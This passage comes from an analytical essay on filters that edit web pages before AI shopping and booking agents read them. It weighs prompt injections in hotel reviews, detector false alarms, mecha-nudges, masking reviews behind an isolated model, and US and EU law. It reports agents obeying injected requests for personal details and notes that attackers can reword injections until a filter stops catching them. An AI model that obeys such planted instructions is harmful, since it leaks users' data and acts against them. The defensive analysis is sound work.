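Some of Liu's results do support filtering. When a form had two unnecessary fields marked "recommended", agents sent a detail the service did not need in 58% of attempts, up from 2.4%. When an injected review asked for a personal detail, agents gave it 41% of the time. So a filter is better used to hide optional fields and injections than countdowns, at least for models like these. The best of the 17 models, Gemma-4-31B, succeeded in 82% of attempts without a filter, and larger models generally did better.

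### Mecha-nudges

All these experiments vary the agent and keep the website fixed, but real sellers can adapt. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) defines a mecha-nudge as a change in how choices are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people. For example, a seller might add "high customer satisfaction" to a product description. A person who can already see the reviews may skip over the phrase, while a shopping agent gives it weight. The definition covers deliberate changes as well as those sellers make by accident or by copying a successful rival. It excludes prompt injection, because that takes away the agent's options.

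To measure such changes, Frey and Ethayarajh use a quantity called usable information. Ordinary information theory asks how much a text reveals to an ideal reader. Usable information asks how much it reveals to a particular kind of reader. Encrypting an English sentence leaves all its information in place for an ideal reader, but a translator without the key can no longer use any of it. The formula is:

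I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here X is the text of a listing, Y is the agent's decision to select the product or pass over it, and V is the kind of model used to predict that decision. H_V(Y) is the model's average surprise at the decision without the listing, and H_V(Y | X) is its average surprise with it. Surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual decision. If the agent selects half the products, a model without the listing can do no better than give each outcome a probability of 50%, so its surprise is 1 bit. If the listing raises the probability it gives the actual decision to 80%, its surprise falls to about 0.32 bits, so the listing contains about 0.68 bits of usable information.

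Frey and Ethayarajh applied this to samples from a collection of more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select each product, and trained a smaller model to predict the decisions. Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contained 0.645 bits of usable information about the decision. Later listings contained 0.143 bits more, about 40% of the largest possible increase. In the example above, that is roughly like raising the probability of the right answer from 78% to 86%.

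They ruled out several simple explanations. Having an AI model reword old listings raised the figure by only 0.018 bits, so AI-polished prose doesn't seem to account for the change. Descriptions of medicines, which follow standard templates, showed no change over the same period. People also found later Etsy listings about as informative as earlier ones.

But the data are observational. Nobody assigned sellers at random to write before or after ChatGPT, so the comparison can't show that ChatGPT caused the change or reveal what sellers intended, as Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge. Another limit matters for filters. The measure records how predictable the agent's decision is, and a listing can make rejection predictable too. The word "junk", for example, was among those that made decisions easier to predict. A seller who describes a chipped vase more honestly may therefore raise the figure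 as much as one who has learned to write flattering copy for an AI agent.

If sellers are adapting in this way, filtering will become harder. Software can find and delete a countdown because it is a separate object, but a mecha-nudge may be a few well-chosen words in an accurate description. To remove it, a filter would have to rewrite the seller's text, and its vendor would have to decide which true statements were too persuasive. Evidence that is designed to mislead, such as a distorted chart, poses the same problem. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) pairs distorted charts with honest ones to test whether agents act differently. Better judgement in the agent is probably a better defence against this kind of influence than more filtering rules.

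### What would weaken the case for filtering

The most useful experiment would run the latest models on untouched, labelled and filtered versions of the same pages. Some advertisements should be the best offer and some countdowns should be real, so that users lose something when the filter hides them. Some of the dark patterns should be newer than the models' training data. If agents served their users about as well on the untouched pages as on the filtered ones, there would be little reason to remove dark patterns by default, though filters would still need to block injections and protect private data. If agents did as well only on the labelled pages, filters should label dark patterns instead of removing them.

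Agents wouldn't need a perfect score to make a filter unnecessary. Suppose an agent missed one pre-ticked insurance box in ten. At €22 each, that would cost travellers an average of €2.20 per booking. A filter that hid a €45 saving in one booking out of twenty would cost them €2.25. The agents in SusBench missed between 63% and 87% of pre-ticked boxes, and at those rates unticking the box for them is easily worthwhile. GPT-5.6-Sol's results suggest it may not stay worthwhile, since pre-ticked extras and bundles by themselves lowered its score by at most 10 points, even with little reasoning.

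## What is lost when content is removed

Whether a filter is worth having depends on what it removes along with the harmful content. Users lose nothing they need when a filter removes an injection in an HTML comment. But reviews, scarcity notices, cookie banners and page footers can contain something the user needs even when they carry attacks, apply pressure or waste tokens.

### Useful content that filters remove

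Hotel reviews contain information that a hotel has no reason to publish. If a filter hides a complaint about building work from a traveller's agent, she will find out about the work only when the noise wakes her. She will probably put it down to bad luck, because her agent's report gave no sign that a reviewer had mentioned it.

Agent Browser Shield keeps the average star rating, which many guests seem to rely on. *The Supply and Demand Effects of Review Platforms* (Lewis and Zervas, 2019) covers hotels in five US states from 2005 to 2014. Over that period, the link between a hotel's average rating and demand for its rooms went from statistically indistinguishable from zero to substantial. *The Welfare Impact of Consumer Reviews* (Lewis, 2020) estimates that demand is about 25% higher for a hotel with one extra star on all three platforms studied. Ratings may not have caused all of that difference,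 because good hotels also attract guests for other reasons. Averages react slowly to new reviews. If 500 guests have given a hotel an average of 4.5 stars, a new one-star review about drilling lowers it only to 4.49.

Scarcity notices are useful when they are true. The extension hides messages such as "Only 3 left" but keeps out-of-stock notices, because PixieBrix thinks the agent needs those to know whether it can buy the item. A true "Only 1 room left" would similarly help the agent judge whether the room will still be available tomorrow. An agent that books at once loses little by missing it. But if the agent messages the traveller at night and waits for her approval, the room may be gone by morning, and she won't know that the site had displayed a warning. The rule therefore does the most harm to people whose agents ask before they buy. A filter can't check the hotel's bookings, but it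 could label the notice as the site's unverified claim instead of hiding it.

A cookie banner offers a legal choice about tracking, and the extension removes it without leaving a placeholder. In the European Union, a site generally needs consent before it sets tracking cookies, so an unanswered banner should mean no tracking. California's privacy law, by contrast, mostly lets companies sell personal data until the person objects. There, removing the banner may take away the traveller's easiest way to refuse, and she is unlikely to notice because tracking doesn't change her booking. Removal does at least stop an agent from clicking "Accept all" just to clear the screen. PixieBrix mentions an alternative, Aarhus University's Consent-O-Matic, which fills in banners instead of deleting them. An agent could likewise give an answer its user chose once for all sites.

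To save tokens, the extension hides page footers, including their legal links. Few travellers need those links while booking. But after a night above a building site, the traveller may ask her agent how to complain, and it may reply that the website has no complaints page. She is more likely to notice this loss than the others, because she knows what she asked for and most hotel websites have a complaints link. The filter could drop the marketing copy and keep the links to terms, cancellation and complaints, which take very few tokens.

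### When does hiding reviews pay?

A rough calculation shows how a vendor might weigh reviews against injections. All the figures are invented. Suppose 20% of hotels have a serious fault that costs a guest $200 in lost sleep or a second booking. Reviews reveal the fault 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm, and an equally good hotel without the fault is available at the same price. The value of reading reviews is then:

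0.20 × 0.80 × $200 = $32 per booking

Suppose also that a successful injection costs the traveller $2,000. Hiding reviews then saves money only if reading them would lead to a successful injection in more than 1.6% of bookings ($32 ÷ $2,000). Other assumptions give very different thresholds.

| Change to the assumptions | Loss from hiding reviews, per booking | Injection risk above which hiding pays |
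|---|---|---|
| None | $32 | 1.6% |
| Only 5% of hotels have a serious fault | $8 | 0.4% |
| The fault costs the guest $1,000 | $160 | 8% |
| The star rating alone reveals half of what the reviews would | $16 | 0.8% |
| A successful injection costs $20,000 | $32 | 0.16% |

The injection risk is the chance that the reviews contain an attack multiplied by the chance that the agent obeys it. The highest rate of obedience that Khodayari and colleagues found for smaller models on pages with visible structure was 1.1%. At that rate, hiding reviews would not be worthwhile under the original assumptions even if every hotel page contained an injection. At the 8% they found for plain text, it would be worthwhile if more than one page in five contained an injection, but their web search suggests that injections are much rarer.

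The calculation still leaves out two reasons for caution. Many people would give up more than $32 a booking to avoid a small chance of losing their savings, and a hijacked agent may also harm people other than the traveller.

An agent can get information from guest reviews without reading them. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that masks reviews but lets the agent send a question about any masked item to an isolated second model. That model reads the item and must answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. The agent could ask whether a guest reports noise before seven in the morning. An instruction to type a card number into another site doesn't fit any of these forms, so it can't reach the agent.

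Nikolić and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks across ten mock websites, and half the tasks required masked content. Agents completed about as many tasks as they did without the filter, but running the models cost between 5% and 84% more. If the computing for one booking costs a dollar, the filter adds at most 84 cents and preserves much of the reviews' value.

A malicious review can still produce a false answer about itself, but not about the other reviews, because the second model reads each review separately. The bigger weakness is that the agent has to ask the right question. If the traveller has not said she sleeps lightly, the agent may ask about cleanliness and never learn about the drilling. An open question, such as what guests complained about, needs a free-text answer, which Nikolić and colleagues allow only after the user approves the wording.

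The filter also has to identify which parts of a page to mask. When a language model did this for Booking.com, people compared its choices with their own. Of all the groups of page elements that the model or the people marked as untrusted, the model wrongly included 15.8% and missed 5.8%.

### False alarms

Masking every review is a deliberate choice, but filters that search for injections also remove harmless text by mistake, and how often they do so varies enormously. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Zhuowen Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors, small models that screen whatever an agent's tools return and discard anything that looks like an attack. To get text certain to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct steps for tasks in two existing test suites, with no attacks, and recorded the results. The table shows four of the detectors on AgentDojo, a suite of 97 tasks in office work,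 travel, banking and chat.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks with at least one false alarm | Injections caught when false alarms are limited to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% |

A single false alarm can end a task, because the agent either never receives the text or has to wait for a person. AgentDojo's tasks produce three or four outputs each, so flagging 30% of outputs is enough to stop most tasks. PIGuard gave the harmless message "Password updated." its highest possible score. On a second suite, which simulates customer service, the worst detector flagged 93.1% of harmless outputs.

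The newer detectors in the table caught more attacks and raised few false alarms, so a vendor doesn't have to choose between missed attacks and false alarms. But Liu tested only published attacks, and an attacker who knew which detector a vendor used could get past it more often than those attacks did.

The detectors often reacted to formatting rather than meaning. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of harmless passages from software documentation, but only 5.6% after Liu removed the markup. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of passages from ordinary web pages, so a vendor that tested it only on those would not have known how badly it handled an agent's other inputs.

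An agent should follow some instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks that an agent can finish only by following at least one such instruction. With no attack and no filter, an agent using GPT-4o, an older model, completed 53.3% of them. Filtering with PIGuard reduced this to 10%, and ProtectAI's detector reduced it to zero. Prompt Guard 2 did not lower completion when there was no attack. Under attack, however, the agent completed only 20.8% of tasks with it, compared with 55.5% without a filter, because the detector discarded everything that came with the injections it found. Even so, 27.2% of the attacks succeeded, down from 37.8% without the detector.

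Filters can also remove harmless text because it sounds like an attack. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports tests of guard models on harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. The Granite model flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, while two other models flagged none. The researchers chose those words themselves, and *PIDS-Bench* (2026) notes that tests built this way may understate how often guard models wrongly flag realistic text. The defences in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) restricted about 1 in 18 harmless passages, mostly ones containing instruction-like language.

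This suggests that detectors may also remove useful hotel reviews, because guests often phrase warnings as instructions. For example, "Ignore the website, the pool is closed" is useful advice, but it begins like a typical prompt injection. None of these tests measured how often detectors remove such reviews.

Other protective software has reduced agents' performance less. In *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a supervising program lowered average completion of 500 harmless web tasks from 81.7% to 79.0%. This 2.7-point drop is similar to the 3.3-point drop that Villa and Tan measured for Prismata, though another defence lowered one agent's completion rate by 7.8 points. Careful exceptions can also limit the loss. Agent Browser Shield deletes text that people can't see but spares text meant for screen readers, partly because Amazon's search results include prices in that text.

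However, completion rates miss much of what a traveller loses. An agent that books a room above a building site has still completed its task. To measure that loss, a test would have to put the decisive fact in a review and score the agent on which hotel it chose.

### Are the reviewers wronged?

The eleven honest guests have lost readers, and they may have a complaint of their own. The philosopher Miranda Fricker offers one way to describe it in *Testimonial Injustice* (2007), where she argues that a hearer wrongs a speaker when prejudice leads the hearer to give the speaker too little credibility. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a black man, despite strong evidence of his innocence. The jurors reach a false verdict and also insult him as someone capable of knowing and telling the truth.

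Fricker counts writing as testimony, so a review could qualify. She also allows that a prejudice can do someone an injustice even if it affects only one part of their life. For example, journal referees who dogmatically reject a research method do an injustice to researchers who use it.

But a filter that masks all reviews doesn't seem to express the prejudice that Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice requires. PixieBrix masks reviews because a stranger could put an injection in one, and it applies the rule to every guest. Masking a guest's review doesn't imply that the guest is a liar, just as scanning an airline passenger doesn't imply that the passenger is a terrorist. Fricker also excludes innocent mistakes. She imagines an ethicist who discounts a man's opinion on ethics because she found him listed under medical sciences and took him for a medic. Even if the ethicist had searched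 carelessly, Fricker would call this a stupid mistake rather than a testimonial injustice. A detector that deletes a warning about the hotel pool makes much the same kind of mistake.

Fricker's related idea of pre-emptive testimonial injustice fits masked reviewers more closely. *Anticipatory Epistemic Injustice* (Lee, 2021) describes this as injustice in which prejudice keeps people from asking members of some group what they think. Fricker says that it "takes place in silence". Masked reviewers are also excluded before anyone has considered their words, but again because of a security rule, not a low opinion of them.

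The verdict could change if a filter's mistakes fell mainly on one group. Detectors react to the form of a text, so they might flag more reviews by people writing in a second language, or by wheelchair users, who have good reason to give each other practical instructions about ramps and doors. Nobody seems to have tested this. A vendor that discovered such a pattern and ignored it could no longer call its mistake innocent. If the vendor were indifferent rather than prejudiced, Fricker's term would not quite fit, but the guests would still have a serious complaint about unequal treatment.

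### One filter for millions of readers

Nobody is owed a listener, so the guests have no complaint against the traveller, who was never obliged to read their reviews. Their complaint is against the vendor. A postman who throws away a letter wrongs the sender, even if the recipient would have thrown it away unread, which would have done the sender no wrong.

A traveller whose filter was on by default never decided to ignore reviews. The vendor might defend itself by saying it is less like a postman than a secretary the recipient employs to sort the mail, but a secretary follows the recipient's wishes.

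The number of people using the filter matters too. When one traveller's filter masks a review, its author loses one reader among thousands. If most travellers book through agents and most agents use the same filter, she has hardly any readers left, although her review is still on the site. Job applicants face a similar problem. If one employer rejects an applicant for a silly reason, he can apply to another, but if every employer uses the same screening software, the others are likely to reject him too.

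Competition between vendors would help only if their filters made different mistakes. Liu found that a detector called InjecGuard gave every text tested the same score as PIGuard did. Switching from one to the other would therefore have helped neither a traveller nor the reviewers.

Reviewers aren't entitled to be read, but they can reasonably expect a company that decides for millions of people to have a good reason for excluding them, and to use a narrower rule if one works about as well. Letting an isolated model answer questions about reviews appears to be such a rule, so masking all reviews by default is hard to justify to the people who wrote them.

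This complaint is usually modest. Fricker thinks that even a localised injustice can ruin a life if it happens repeatedly and concerns something central to that life, but hotel reviews are central to few people's lives. When a guest's report of a faulty gas heater is removed, later guests have the most to lose.

A widely shared filter would also change the figures in the calculation, which assumed a fixed share of bad hotels. If complaints no longer reduce a hotel's bookings, it has less reason to move guests away from the building work. Guests may also stop writing reviews. Lee describes people who avoid coming out or disclosing a mental illness because they expect a poor reception. Those cases are far more serious, but a guest who knows that agents read only star ratings has little reason to write three paragraphs. People who still read reviews themselves would then find fewer.

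Attackers would gain little by planting injections in reviews that hardly any agent reads, so a shared filter would protect even travellers who had no filter. But the attackers would probably move to text that agents can't do without, such as room descriptions.

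## Who can inspect, contest and answer for the edits

A guest can object to a filter that masks her review only if she knows about it, and a traveller can blame the filter for a bad room only if she can show what it hid. Usually neither will know that anything was hidden, so a vendor whose filter follows a poor rule may never hear a complaint. One test from the debate on nudging is whether the people who use this kind of influence could openly defend it.

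### The publicity test

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that the principles of a just society must be public. Citizens should be able to know and accept them, aware that everyone else does too. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein adapted this idea into a rule that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its citizens. They recommend the same rule to private companies. They think that a policy officials would be embarrassed to reveal is probably bad, and that hiding a policy from people shows them too little respect.

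Surviving publicity can mean that an influence still works once people know about it, or that the people responsible can still defend it. Automatic pension enrolment usually meets both standards. A surprise inspection of a restaurant kitchen would fail if the city announced the date, but the city can easily defend a policy of inspecting without notice. Thaler and Sunstein's standard is whether the policy is defensible, which seems right for filters too.

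Luc Bovens (2009), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, argues that a watchful person should be able to detect each nudge, so announcing a general policy is not enough. If a government announced that it puts subliminal anti-smoking messages into television programmes, viewers still couldn't spot any particular message. A vendor can similarly disclose that it runs a filter, what the filter's rules are, or what the filter did to a particular page.

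| What the vendor discloses | What the traveller learns | What Agent Browser Shield offers |
|---|---|---|
| That a filter exists | Something may be missing | She knows if she installed it, but perhaps not if her employer did |
| The filter's rules | It hides guests' reviews on some sites | Public descriptions of all 28 rules, without the injection patterns |
| Each edit | It masked twelve reviews of this hotel | Marks on the elements it changed, but nothing where it removed an advertisement |

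PixieBrix labels every element it inserts or modifies with the name of the responsible rule, and adds a separate mark to each box it unticks. The agent receives these marks, but the traveller doesn't unless she opens the page in that browser and inspects its code.

Bovens's condition requires only that the traveller could find an edit if she looked, so a list of what the filter removed would meet it. The agent needs to tell her unprompted only about edits that might change her mind, such as the twelve missing reviews.

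### Keeping the injection patterns secret

PixieBrix says that the patterns in its rule against known injections are "intentionally not reproduced in docs". It gives no reason there, but the obvious one is that attackers would reword their injections to avoid the patterns. A vendor could give its users this reason and most would agree, so the secrecy passes the publicity test, even though publishing the patterns themselves would make them less effective. Tax authorities similarly defend their audits without revealing how they choose which returns to check.

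Security engineers may still doubt that the secrecy achieves much. Cryptographers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and a list of patterns has no key. An attacker can install Agent Browser Shield, put an injection on his own page and reword it until the filter no longer catches it, so keeping the list out of the documentation slows down careless attackers more than determined ones.

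It also makes honest mistakes harder to contest. The guest who writes "Ignore the website, the pool is closed" can't look up whether her warning matches a pattern. PixieBrix accepts reports on GitHub of wrongly hidden content and asks for the rule's name and the page's address, but the guest would first have to discover that a filter had hidden her review.

A vendor could keep its attack-detection patterns secret and still publish an outside measurement of how often they hide harmless reviews. It could also let site owners ask whether a particular page matches those patterns. The security reason for secrecy applies only to rules against attackers. A vendor gains no security by concealing that it drops page footers, or that it ignores sources critical of its owner, as Grok's instructions briefly required.

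### Notes that sighted users cannot see

Agent Browser Shield deletes text that a site has made transparent, shrunk to nothing or coloured to match the background. Yet two of its rules insert text that a sighted person can't see. One adds search instructions on sites such as Amazon and Wikipedia, and the other adds warnings about services that are hard to cancel.

This is less of a double standard than it seems, because the rule against hidden text exempts anything marked for screen readers, whoever wrote it, and PixieBrix delivers its own notes in that form. A site can address agents the same way. So can an attacker, in which case the injection patterns are the only defense. A blind person using the browser with a screen reader would also hear PixieBrix's notes.

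PixieBrix could argue that the notes help the user, while an injection harms her. That difference is real but not a sufficient defence, because anyone who slips text to an agent can claim to be helping. Mobian, for example, might say that Ally's questions and answers in TIME's machine edition help people looking for a bank.

Consent is a better defence, because a traveller who installs the extension has agreed to let PixieBrix write notes to her agent, which she never agreed to let the author of a prompt injection do. She hasn't agreed to be misled, so the notes have to be true. The site's owner hasn't agreed to anything, and can fairly complain if the agent mistakes PixieBrix's words for the site's. PixieBrix can largely answer that complaint by naming the source in the note, as it does when it credits a warning to the volunteer directory JustDeleteMe.

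Accuracy is less certain. JustDeleteMe grades how hard it is to delete an account, but PixieBrix presents those grades as the difficulty of cancelling. A service that lets people stop paying with one click but never erases their accounts might carry a warning that cancelling is "impossible". PixieBrix also ships a stored copy of the directory, so a company that improves its process keeps its old grade until someone updates the copy.

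Errors like these are the best argument for open source code. PixieBrix publishes the code, so anyone can find the mistake and report it. But the published code shows the traveller only what the rules are, not what they did on her hotel's page, and a company may be running its own version with different defaults.

In most cases PixieBrix could make the notes visible to people. It already does so for extras in the basket, where a person sees the same label as the agent. It says it wants to help agents without changing what people see, but visible notes would distract no one when an agent browses alone.

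### American law on filtering tools

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is best known for protecting websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Section 230(c)(2)(B) also protects companies that give people the technical means to restrict access to material that the company or the user considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Congress said it wanted to encourage tools that give users more control over what they receive.

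The first important test of the provision involved Zango, whose software gave people free videos and games in return for viewing advertisements. Kaspersky's security software blocked it, and Zango sued. In 2009 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Zango v. Kaspersky* that the provision protects makers of filtering software as well as websites. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but warned that a company could abuse this protection to block its competitors.

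Malwarebytes began flagging programs from Enigma Software, a rival security software company, as "potentially unwanted," and Enigma accused it of doing so for anticompetitive reasons. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit held, by two votes to one, that section 230 does not protect a company that blocks a rival's product for such reasons, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived much of Enigma's lawsuit, holding that "malicious" and "threat" are factual claims that a court can check, while "potentially unwanted" is an opinion. Under the court's earlier decision in *Zango*, section 230 still protects filter makers that have no anticompetitive motive.

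Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to use the provision against a platform rather than a rival. He planned a browser extension, Unfollow Everything 2.0, that would let people empty their Facebook feeds by unfollowing everyone at once. Meta had threatened the developer of an earlier version, so in 2024 Zuckerman asked a federal court to declare in advance that section 230(c)(2)(B) protected him. EFF's *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024), filed by the digital rights group and two allies, argued that the law's stated policy and legislative history supported him. The judge dismissed the case that November because Zuckerman had not yet built the tool, but left him free to sue again and did not decide whether the provision protects such a tool. Even if it does, protection from a lawsuit would not oblige Meta to let the tool work.

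None of these disputes involved an AI agent. The statute covers software that filters, chooses or digests content, which describes an agent's filter well. It also requires a link to a server that many users can reach, and Kaspersky qualified partly because its customers downloaded updates from such a server. A filter that never contacts its maker might not qualify.

What the filter does to the page probably matters more. Removing an injection restricts access to objectionable material, so section 230 fits. Dropping a footer to save tokens also restricts access, but a link to the complaints page is hard to call objectionable. Rewriting a button or inserting a note restricts nothing, and the filter's maker is responsible for its own words. If PixieBrix wrongly tells an agent that a service is impossible to cancel, the service could cite the 2023 *Enigma* ruling. American law may therefore give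 more protection to a company that silently hides a rival's hotel to save tokens or block attacks than to one that labels the hotel inaccurately. That is a poor incentive if labels usually do less harm than hiding does.

The rival could rely on *Enigma* if it could prove the vendor's motive, but a vendor that hides sponsored listings can nearly always give an innocent reason for doing so. Section 230 also does not affect intellectual property law, so it would not be a defense to a copyright claim like Axel Springer's.

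Section 230's protection is less useful to a small company if it has to litigate a whole case to get it. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Meta could not appeal an early section 230 ruling against it until the lower court finished the case, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). Meta can pay to litigate for that long, but the maker of a free browser extension may have to settle.

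### European law on manipulative design

The European Union regulates the manipulation more directly. Article 25 of its Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to decide freely. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the article has large gaps. Article 25 excludes practices that the EU's older consumer and data protection laws already cover, and it applies only to platforms, so it doesn't cover a hotel that sells only its own rooms.

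Those older laws do cover some of what is on the Lisbon page. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a trader who uses a pre-ticked box to obtain an extra payment generally has to refund it, so the traveller could probably get her €22 back if she noticed the charge.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface (Article 10). Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, reports that ten dark patterns would be unlawful in all circumstances, including creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. If the ban worked, there would be fewer manipulative patterns to filter. Filters that remove scarcity notices indiscriminately would also do more harm, because a larger share of the remaining notices would be true.

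The ban's wording concerns the behaviour of consumers, but the proposal treats an agent as acting for the consumer who uses it. A site would therefore have only a weak argument that a trick aimed at software influences no consumer.

The Digital Fairness Act has separate rules for AI shopping agents, and Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, considers them especially important. In comments collected in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), he says that neither the Digital Services Act nor the EU's AI Act regulates such agents. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, describes the main duties in Article 26. On first use, the consumer must choose whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet criteria she sets, or none. If the agent's provider is paid to propose a contract or has a conflict of interest with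 the seller, it must disclose this and ask her to confirm the contract, even if she chose to confirm none.

A booking agent whose vendor earns a commission from the Lisbon hotel would therefore have to stop and disclose it. This would help the traveller, but the requirement covers only the contract the agent proposes. She would learn the price, the seller's identity and the commission, but not that a filter had masked a complaint about drilling on the page the agent read beforehand. A separate filter maker such as PixieBrix may fall outside Article 26, because its software makes no contracts.

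All this may change, because the European Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on the text of the Digital Fairness Act. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists AI agents among the parts of the Act that still need careful analysis. Busch and colleagues' collection cites a timetable under which the law would apply in full by 2030.

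### Logs, switches and audits

An edit log would record what the filter removed, when, and under which rule. Few travellers would read it before a trip, and they should not be expected to. It would be most useful afterwards, when a traveller wants to know why her agent chose a room above a building site. The hotel may have changed its page by then, so the log would have to include the removed text, stored where the agent cannot read it. The log would reveal a lot about its owner's habits, so it should stay on her device or expire.

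An off switch is easier to build, and Agent Browser Shield has one for each rule and separate settings for each site. But it only helps people who already suspect a problem. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) makes a similar objection to the European Commission's plan to make companies let people turn off addictive features such as autoplay. She argues that this leaves users to protect themselves from designs that companies have tested on them, and that more settings will annoy people as cookie banners did. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting their business.

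Turning off a filter, unlike turning off autoplay, can be dangerous. A traveller shouldn't have to give up her protection against injections to see the reviews, which is a reason to give each filter its own switch. The agent shouldn't be able to operate the switches, because an injection that gets through could make it turn off the remaining filters. An employee whose company manages the browser may have no switches.

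RFC 3238 includes access to the original page among its conditions. This access is more useful to sites and researchers than to the traveller, because sites and researchers can compare many pages before and after filtering.

That comparison is the basis of an outside audit, which can reveal patterns that no single user would see. Suppose an auditor runs a filter on 1,000 complaints about hotels that pay the vendor a commission and 1,000 similar complaints about hotels that don't. If the filter removes 60 from the first group and 20 from the second, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor could also examine secret injection patterns in confidence. But vendors can update filters daily, so a good result in March is weak evidence of how the filter behaves in June, and an auditor paid by the vendor has a reason to be lenient.

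People who write reviews gain least from these remedies. If a booking platform deletes a guest's review for breaking its rules, the Digital Services Act generally entitles her to a statement of reasons and a way to complain. She gets neither if an agent's filter masks the same review for a million travellers, because the filter's maker doesn't host it. Filter makers could at least tell sites how often they mask reviews, and the sites could tell the reviewers.

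### A market in filters

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford, wants to give people a choice of filters. He thinks no private company has the capacity or legitimacy to decide what a whole country should read. He and his colleagues proposed that large platforms hand over much of their content moderation to competing companies, whose software, which they call middleware, would sit on top of the platform and change what each user sees. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) gives the example of a product search that shows only eco-friendly goods.

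Fukuyama acknowledged several difficulties. Platforms said that small companies couldn't sort so much content quickly enough. Only one firm, NewsGuard, seemed to be selling accuracy ratings, which suggested that few people would pay for them, and he thought the government might have to make platforms share their advertising revenue. Critics added that some middleware would deliberately spread falsehoods. He replied that his aim was to reduce the platforms' power, not to stamp out falsehood.

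Some of these problems are smaller for agents. A filter can work on one page at a time inside the browser, as Agent Browser Shield does, without the platform's help. Shorter pages save money, which gives people a reason to pay for filtering. A traveller could also choose a filter from a consumer group that doesn't sell rooms.

She would have a real choice only if the agent's vendor let her plug in another company's filter. According to the law firm Freshfields, earlier EU suggestions included a right to use digital assistants and protection for consumers' freedom to choose between them. Neither would clearly cover a filter inside an assistant. Vendors would have a legitimate reason to resist, because a filter has access to everything the agent reads, and a malicious one could steal that data or insert its own instructions. A sensible compromise would be to keep the vendor's protection against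 injections fixed and open the rest to competitors. Most people would still keep the default filter, so it would need scrutiny even with competition.

### Who answers for a bad booking

Suppose the Lisbon hotel posts its own notice about the building work, and a filter removes the notice as clutter. The agent books the room, and after one night the traveller moves to another hotel and pays twice. No court appears to have decided a case like this, so any answer has to come from more general rules.

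She will probably have to pay the first hotel. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In Europe, the Commission's proposal would confirm that consumers keep all their rights when they use an agent. But the EU's fourteen-day right to cancel an online purchase doesn't cover hotel rooms for specific dates. Making her pay seems fair to the hotel, which told its visitors about the work.

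The agent's vendor is a more natural target if it chose the filter. It offered to find her a suitable room and then removed information the agent needed to find one. Her legal claim may still be weak, because terms of service often limit what a vendor owes, and courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software and doesn't let manufacturers exclude liability by contract. It provides compensation for injury and damaged property, but not for an extra hotel bill. If the filter had removed a warning about a faulty gas heater and the traveller had been poisoned, the directive could apply.

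A separate filter maker might invoke section 230 in the United States. The provision's wording is broad enough to cover claims by users as well as by blocked companies, but it protects the filtering of objectionable material, and a notice about building work hardly fits that description.

Whoever chose a rule seems morally responsible for what it predictably hides, unless the person who bears the loss knowingly accepted that risk. If the traveller turned on a rule labelled as hiding hotel notices, much of the responsibility is hers. If the vendor turned it on without telling her, the vendor should pay for the second hotel. If her employer chose the settings, the employer should pay. PixieBrix would share the blame for a careless default, even though it charges nothing, because it knows most people never change defaults.

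Responsibility is harder to divide when the filter works correctly but the agent still makes a mistake. PixieBrix tells agents to note a flagged extra and continue, leaving it in the basket unless the user has asked them to remove it. An agent that follows this advice may buy insurance that the filter had correctly marked as unrequested. PixieBrix wrote the advice and the agent's vendor decided to use it, so neither can put all the blame on the other.

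The traveller's agent will have recorded that it found nothing wrong with the room, and the hotel may have taken the notice down when the work ended. Unless someone kept a copy of what the filter removed, she would also have to prove that there was a warning, which neither she nor her agent ever saw.
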